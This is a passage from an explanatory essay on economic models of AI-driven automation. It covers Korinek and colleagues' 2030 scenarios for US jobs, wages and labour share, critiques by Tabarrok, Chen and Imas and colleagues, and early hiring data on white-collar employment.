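Such a slowdown would let wages rise forever in Korinek and Suh's model. In Farboodi and colleagues' data model, wages rise at first but stagnate in the long run, even when capital accumulates and output grows explosively. Korinek and Suh assume that machines cannot do tasks beyond the frontier at any price, so wages in those tasks can keep rising. In the data model, machines can do those tasks, only less efficiently, and no firm will pay a worker more than a machine would cost for the same task. More data makes machines better at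 that task but also more valuable elsewhere, so the cost of replacing the worker levels off, much as it does under Restrepo's cap.

Bottlenecks, which protected workers in the earlier models, hurt them here in the long run. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the economy needs more of the tasks that people still do, and doing them generates the data needed to automate them. If tasks are easy enough to substitute, firms concentrate their capital where data is already plentiful, so the other tasks never generate enough data to be automated and wages can grow without limit. Workers lose this protection if data from one task also improves machines at others, through links that eventually connect every task. AI researchers disagree about how well skills transfer in this way.

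The slow pace of automation in the model depends on training data coming from ordinary work. But AI companies also hire lawyers, doctors and bankers specifically to produce training data. Farboodi and colleagues see this as a way to start automating tasks that AI cannot yet do at all, after which ordinary production would supply the data. If companies kept buying data for the tasks where it is scarcest, automation could be considerably faster than the model predicts.

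## Job loss and job switching on the way to 2030

Acemoglu's model and Korinek and Suh's model both assume full employment. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek and colleagues keep the task model but drop that assumption. They work out what would happen to US jobs and wages by 2030 at three speeds of AI progress. Anthropic's research institute published the paper in September 2026. Anthropic sells AI, but it also released a tool that lets anyone change the assumptions and rerun the model.

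### How automation leads to unemployment

The model has two groups of workers, who earn the same wage at the start. One group works in cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of US workers. The other group includes everyone else, from electricians to cleaners. In the model, AI affects only the tasks in cognitive occupations.

AI either automates a cognitive task or helps a worker do it faster, and in both cases firms need fewer cognitive workers. Assistance makes the task cheaper, so firms want more of the task done, but at the model's elasticity of 0.5 the extra demand uses only half the time saved. Meanwhile, the economy produces more, which raises demand for electricians and cleaners.

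Firms would keep all their staff if cognitive pay immediately fell far enough. Korinek and colleagues assume that it falls slowly, closing half the remaining gap to that level each year, so in the meantime firms want fewer workers than they have. They first stop replacing people who quit, about 0.6% of cognitive staff a month in normal times. If demand for workers falls faster than that, they lay people off.

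People who leave cognitive jobs then find few openings in their own line of work and have trouble getting hired in any other. A software engineer, for example, cannot quickly become an electrician. Korinek and colleagues use data on how often unemployed Americans change occupation to calculate that looking for work in the other group of occupations is normally only 17% as effective as looking in one's own. Unemployment rises when cognitive occupations shed workers faster than the rest of the economy hires them.

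Automation also raises demand for capital. As in the worked example, capital owners receive more of the gain until investors have built enough capital to meet that demand.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Seven inputs define a scenario. Five describe AI, and the last two describe how quickly displaced workers find other jobs.

| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
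| Share of the work in those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of looking for work in the other group | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| Share of needed extra jobs that growing occupations advertise each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

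Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work done with AI, which was about 1.4% in mid-2026 by the same calculation. The formula Acemoglu used then gives a TFP gain of 0.7% in the modest scenario, almost the same as his 0.66%, and 13.4% in the extreme scenario.

The last two rows have the least evidence behind them because AI has not yet displaced enough workers to measure how they fare. Managers and professionals change groups less often than sales and office workers, and fitting the model to them alone would give a search effectiveness of about 9%. The 4% in the extreme scenario is a guess, based on the idea that mass displacement would make switching much harder. Jobs are also advertised faster in that scenario, which has the opposite effect and keeps unemployment down.

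| Outcome in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
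| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment shrinks slowly enough that firms could make most of the cuts by leaving vacancies unfilled. By 2030, about seven in ten of the workers lost from cognitive occupations have moved to other occupations. In the extreme scenario, fewer than four in ten have done so, and overall unemployment is higher than its annual peak after the 2008 financial crisis.

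The model overstates the earnings of workers who switch occupations. In the model, a laid-off accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, which in the extreme scenario is about 50% more than accountants who kept their jobs earn. Korinek and colleagues cite evidence that displaced workers usually lose 10% to 20% of their pay when they find new work, and that the losses fall mainly on those who change occupation.

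Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. To compare them with what people expect, they surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 about AI's abilities, how much people will use it, how much time it saves, whether it will replace or assist workers, and how long a displaced worker would take to find a job in a new occupation. They then ran the model on the answers of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment at 4.6%. Views varied widely, and about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it. According to Anthropic's web page for the model, *What will our economic future look like?*, about a tenth of respondents gave answers in line with the extreme scenario.

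Respondents did not forecast GDP or unemployment themselves, and the result depends on how Korinek and colleagues measured AI's abilities. They listed eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, and asked when AI would do each as well as a skilled professional. The median answer implied that AI could do 71% of cognitive work by 2030. But when they asked people in cognitive jobs about their own working hours, the median answer was 27%. That is about 17% of all work in the economy, less than in the modest scenario.

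### Labour share and labour income

Without AI, workers would receive $60 of every $100 of output in 2030. In the extreme scenario, output rises to $132 and workers receive 45% of it, which is still about $60. Capital owners' income rises from $40 to about $73, so they receive the entire gain.

About $12 of the workers' $60 also shifts from cognitive occupations to other occupations. Korinek and colleagues calculate that compensating cognitive occupations for their loss would require a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. They point out that no government has compensated workers for technological change on that scale.

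Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, is more optimistic, concluding from the same arithmetic that labour's share of income can fall without labour income falling. When he ran the model for ten years instead of four, workers as a group needed compensation only in the modest scenario.

He also thinks that the adjustment would be easier than Korinek and colleagues suggest. Young people can choose nursing over accounting as older accountants retire, so fewer accountants would have to retrain as nurses, though he accepts that this matters little by 2030. In his view, governments could also tax consumption instead of wages. He estimates that, at a labour share of 45%, workers would pay about 45 cents more in consumption tax for each dollar cut from their wage tax, leaving them about 55 cents better off. This would help workers in general, but an electrician whose pay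 had risen by a third would benefit along with the accountant, and someone without a job would get no wage tax cut.

The finding that labour income hardly changes depends on how fast capital expands. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in what it costs to rent. They also report results for other values, from which total labour income follows:

| Growth in capital per 1% rise in its rental cost | GDP | Average wage | Labour share | Labour income ($60 without AI) |
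|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21% | −9% | 41% | $50 |
| 3% | +32% | +10% | 45% | $60 |
| 6% | +37% | +18% | 47% | $64 |
| Unlimited | +43% | +30% | 49% | $70 |

All four rows describe the extreme scenario. The last row is the case in Caselli and Manning's proof, where the return to capital never rises. In the first row, workers as a group lose a sixth of their income while the economy grows by a fifth.

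Korinek and colleagues concede that 3% is more than five years of saving at historical rates would produce. They chose it because much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which investors can finance from anywhere in the world and build within a year or two. That is reasonable for chips, but less so if power supplies or construction delay the data centres. In a less favourable case, they combine the substantial scenario's technology with the extreme scenario's disruption and slow-growing capital. GDP then rises by 7.2%, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain. A falling labour share can leave labour income intact, as Tabarrok argues, but the model does not show that it will.

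The unemployment figures similarly depend on how fast wages adjust. If cognitive workers' pay in the extreme scenario fell immediately to the level at which firms would employ everyone, it would end up 42% lower than without AI, and only 2.6% of them would be unemployed. If pay closed only a tenth of the gap to that level each year, it would be 2.8% higher than without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. So with fully flexible wages, the model gives a result like Korinek and Suh's, in which people keep working but for much less pay.

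### What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues assume that the economy sells everything it can produce. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, considers what happens if demand falls short. Workers spend more of each dollar they receive than owners of capital do, so a shift from wages to profits reduces consumer spending. Firms with weak sales then cut costs by automating faster, which lowers wages and spending again. The effect could be large because the top fifth of US earners, many of them in jobs exposed to AI, account for roughly half or more of consumer spending.

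In Chen's model, the labour share holds up if new tasks appear faster than AI takes over old ones. Otherwise, it settles at a lower level if AI improves slowly and falls to zero if AI improves faster than a threshold rate. Chen calls the model a stress test, not a forecast. The threshold is the weakest part of the model because its proof contains an error. In the equation Chen uses to derive it, faster displacement makes the labour share more stable, the opposite of what he concludes.

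The underlying worry does not depend on a threshold. Suppose workers spend 70 cents of every dollar they receive and owners of capital spend 30 cents. In the extreme scenario, consumption would then rise from $54 to about $64 while output rose from $100 to $132. Investment or government spending would have to make up the difference. Investment might do so for a while, since the scenario requires 56% more capital than an economy without AI. The danger is that data centre construction slows while layoffs continue.

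In the scenarios, AI also spreads along smooth curves. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *The Economics of Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind essay, that the economy will change most when AI agents become good at working together, an ability that tests of single agents do not measure. In the accompanying paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), they model firms whose output depends on their members' skills and how well they coordinate.

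A larger firm can divide up its work more finely, but its members lose more time to meetings and misunderstandings. In the paper's main example, the best size for a firm is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1, where c is its members' average coordination score. A score of 0.75, typical of the human specialists in the example, gives a best size of 6 members. A score of 0.9 gives about 16, and 0.99 gives 174. If the score is above 1, every additional member makes the others more productive, and in a large enough market a single giant AI firm takes over.

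Two further examples show that job losses can be gradual or sudden. In the first, AI gets better at coding and writing but not at coordination, and a firm that employs both people and AI gradually reduces its human specialists from 4.6 to none. In the second, AI improves only at coordination. All twelve human specialists keep their jobs until AI's score reaches about 0.85. At that point, AI-only firms become cheaper than firms made up of people, and the specialists all lose their jobs at once.

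That collapse comes well before AI's coordination score passes 1, so it does not require a giant firm. It happens because whole firms go out of business instead of cutting staff. It is sharp partly because the human firms in the example are identical. In a real industry, costs differ between firms, so they would close one after another. The numbers are illustrative, and Imas and colleagues consider today's AI agents still fairly poor at coordinating.

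Korinek and colleagues also leave out robots, which is largely why their scenarios end in 2030. In the extreme scenario, wages outside cognitive work rise by a third because AI cannot do those jobs. If robots could do them, displaced office workers would have far fewer jobs to move into.

### What labour data show so far

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, and almost all the difference between them appears after 2027. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*) that the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing. A falling labour share would not show which scenario is unfolding, because the share was shrinking long before AI. Axios reports that it hit a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026, on a different measure from the model's 60%.

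Hiring may be a better early sign, because firms in the model stop replacing people before they lay anyone off. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) studied 34.8 million job postings by US public companies. They measured how closely each company's share price moved with weekly growth in the use of AI agents on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of AI models. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with 2.1% lower growth in job postings over the following six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine.

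To check whether those companies were about to cut hiring anyway, Borri and colleagues compared job postings before and after the September 2025 release of Claude Code 2.0, a tool for running AI agents. Before the release, posting growth at more exposed companies was not significantly different. In the six months after it, their postings grew 4.7% less for each standard deviation of exposure. The difference was concentrated in non-senior jobs, with no significant effect on senior ones.

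They found no fall in advertised wages either. Imas expects AI to affect wages before employment, but this evidence better fits Korinek and colleagues' model, in which wages adjust slowly. The evidence is not conclusive, because losing mostly junior postings would by itself tend to raise average advertised pay.

The study covers only 18% of the postings in its database because it leaves out private companies and public employers. Its measure of AI exposure is based on share prices over about 26 weeks at a time, and investors may be wrong about which companies AI will affect. The study also compares companies, so it cannot show whether total hiring fell. And a company may advertise fewer jobs because fewer of its staff are leaving, even if its total staff stays the same.

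Data on actual jobs are consistent with this. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research organisation, that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from hires that firms never made, and the institute names AI as one possible cause.

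Roughly 100 million Americans work in cognitive occupations, so 1.5 million missing jobs would be a shortfall of about 1.5%. If AI had caused all of it, the loss would already exceed the modest scenario's figure for 2030. But the estimate assumes that the pre-pandemic trend would have continued, and employment began to fall long before AI agents were widely used. Agents accounted for 0.3% of AI use on OpenRouter in January 2025 and 77% in September 2026. Higher interest rates and cutbacks after the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 could explain much of the earlier decline.
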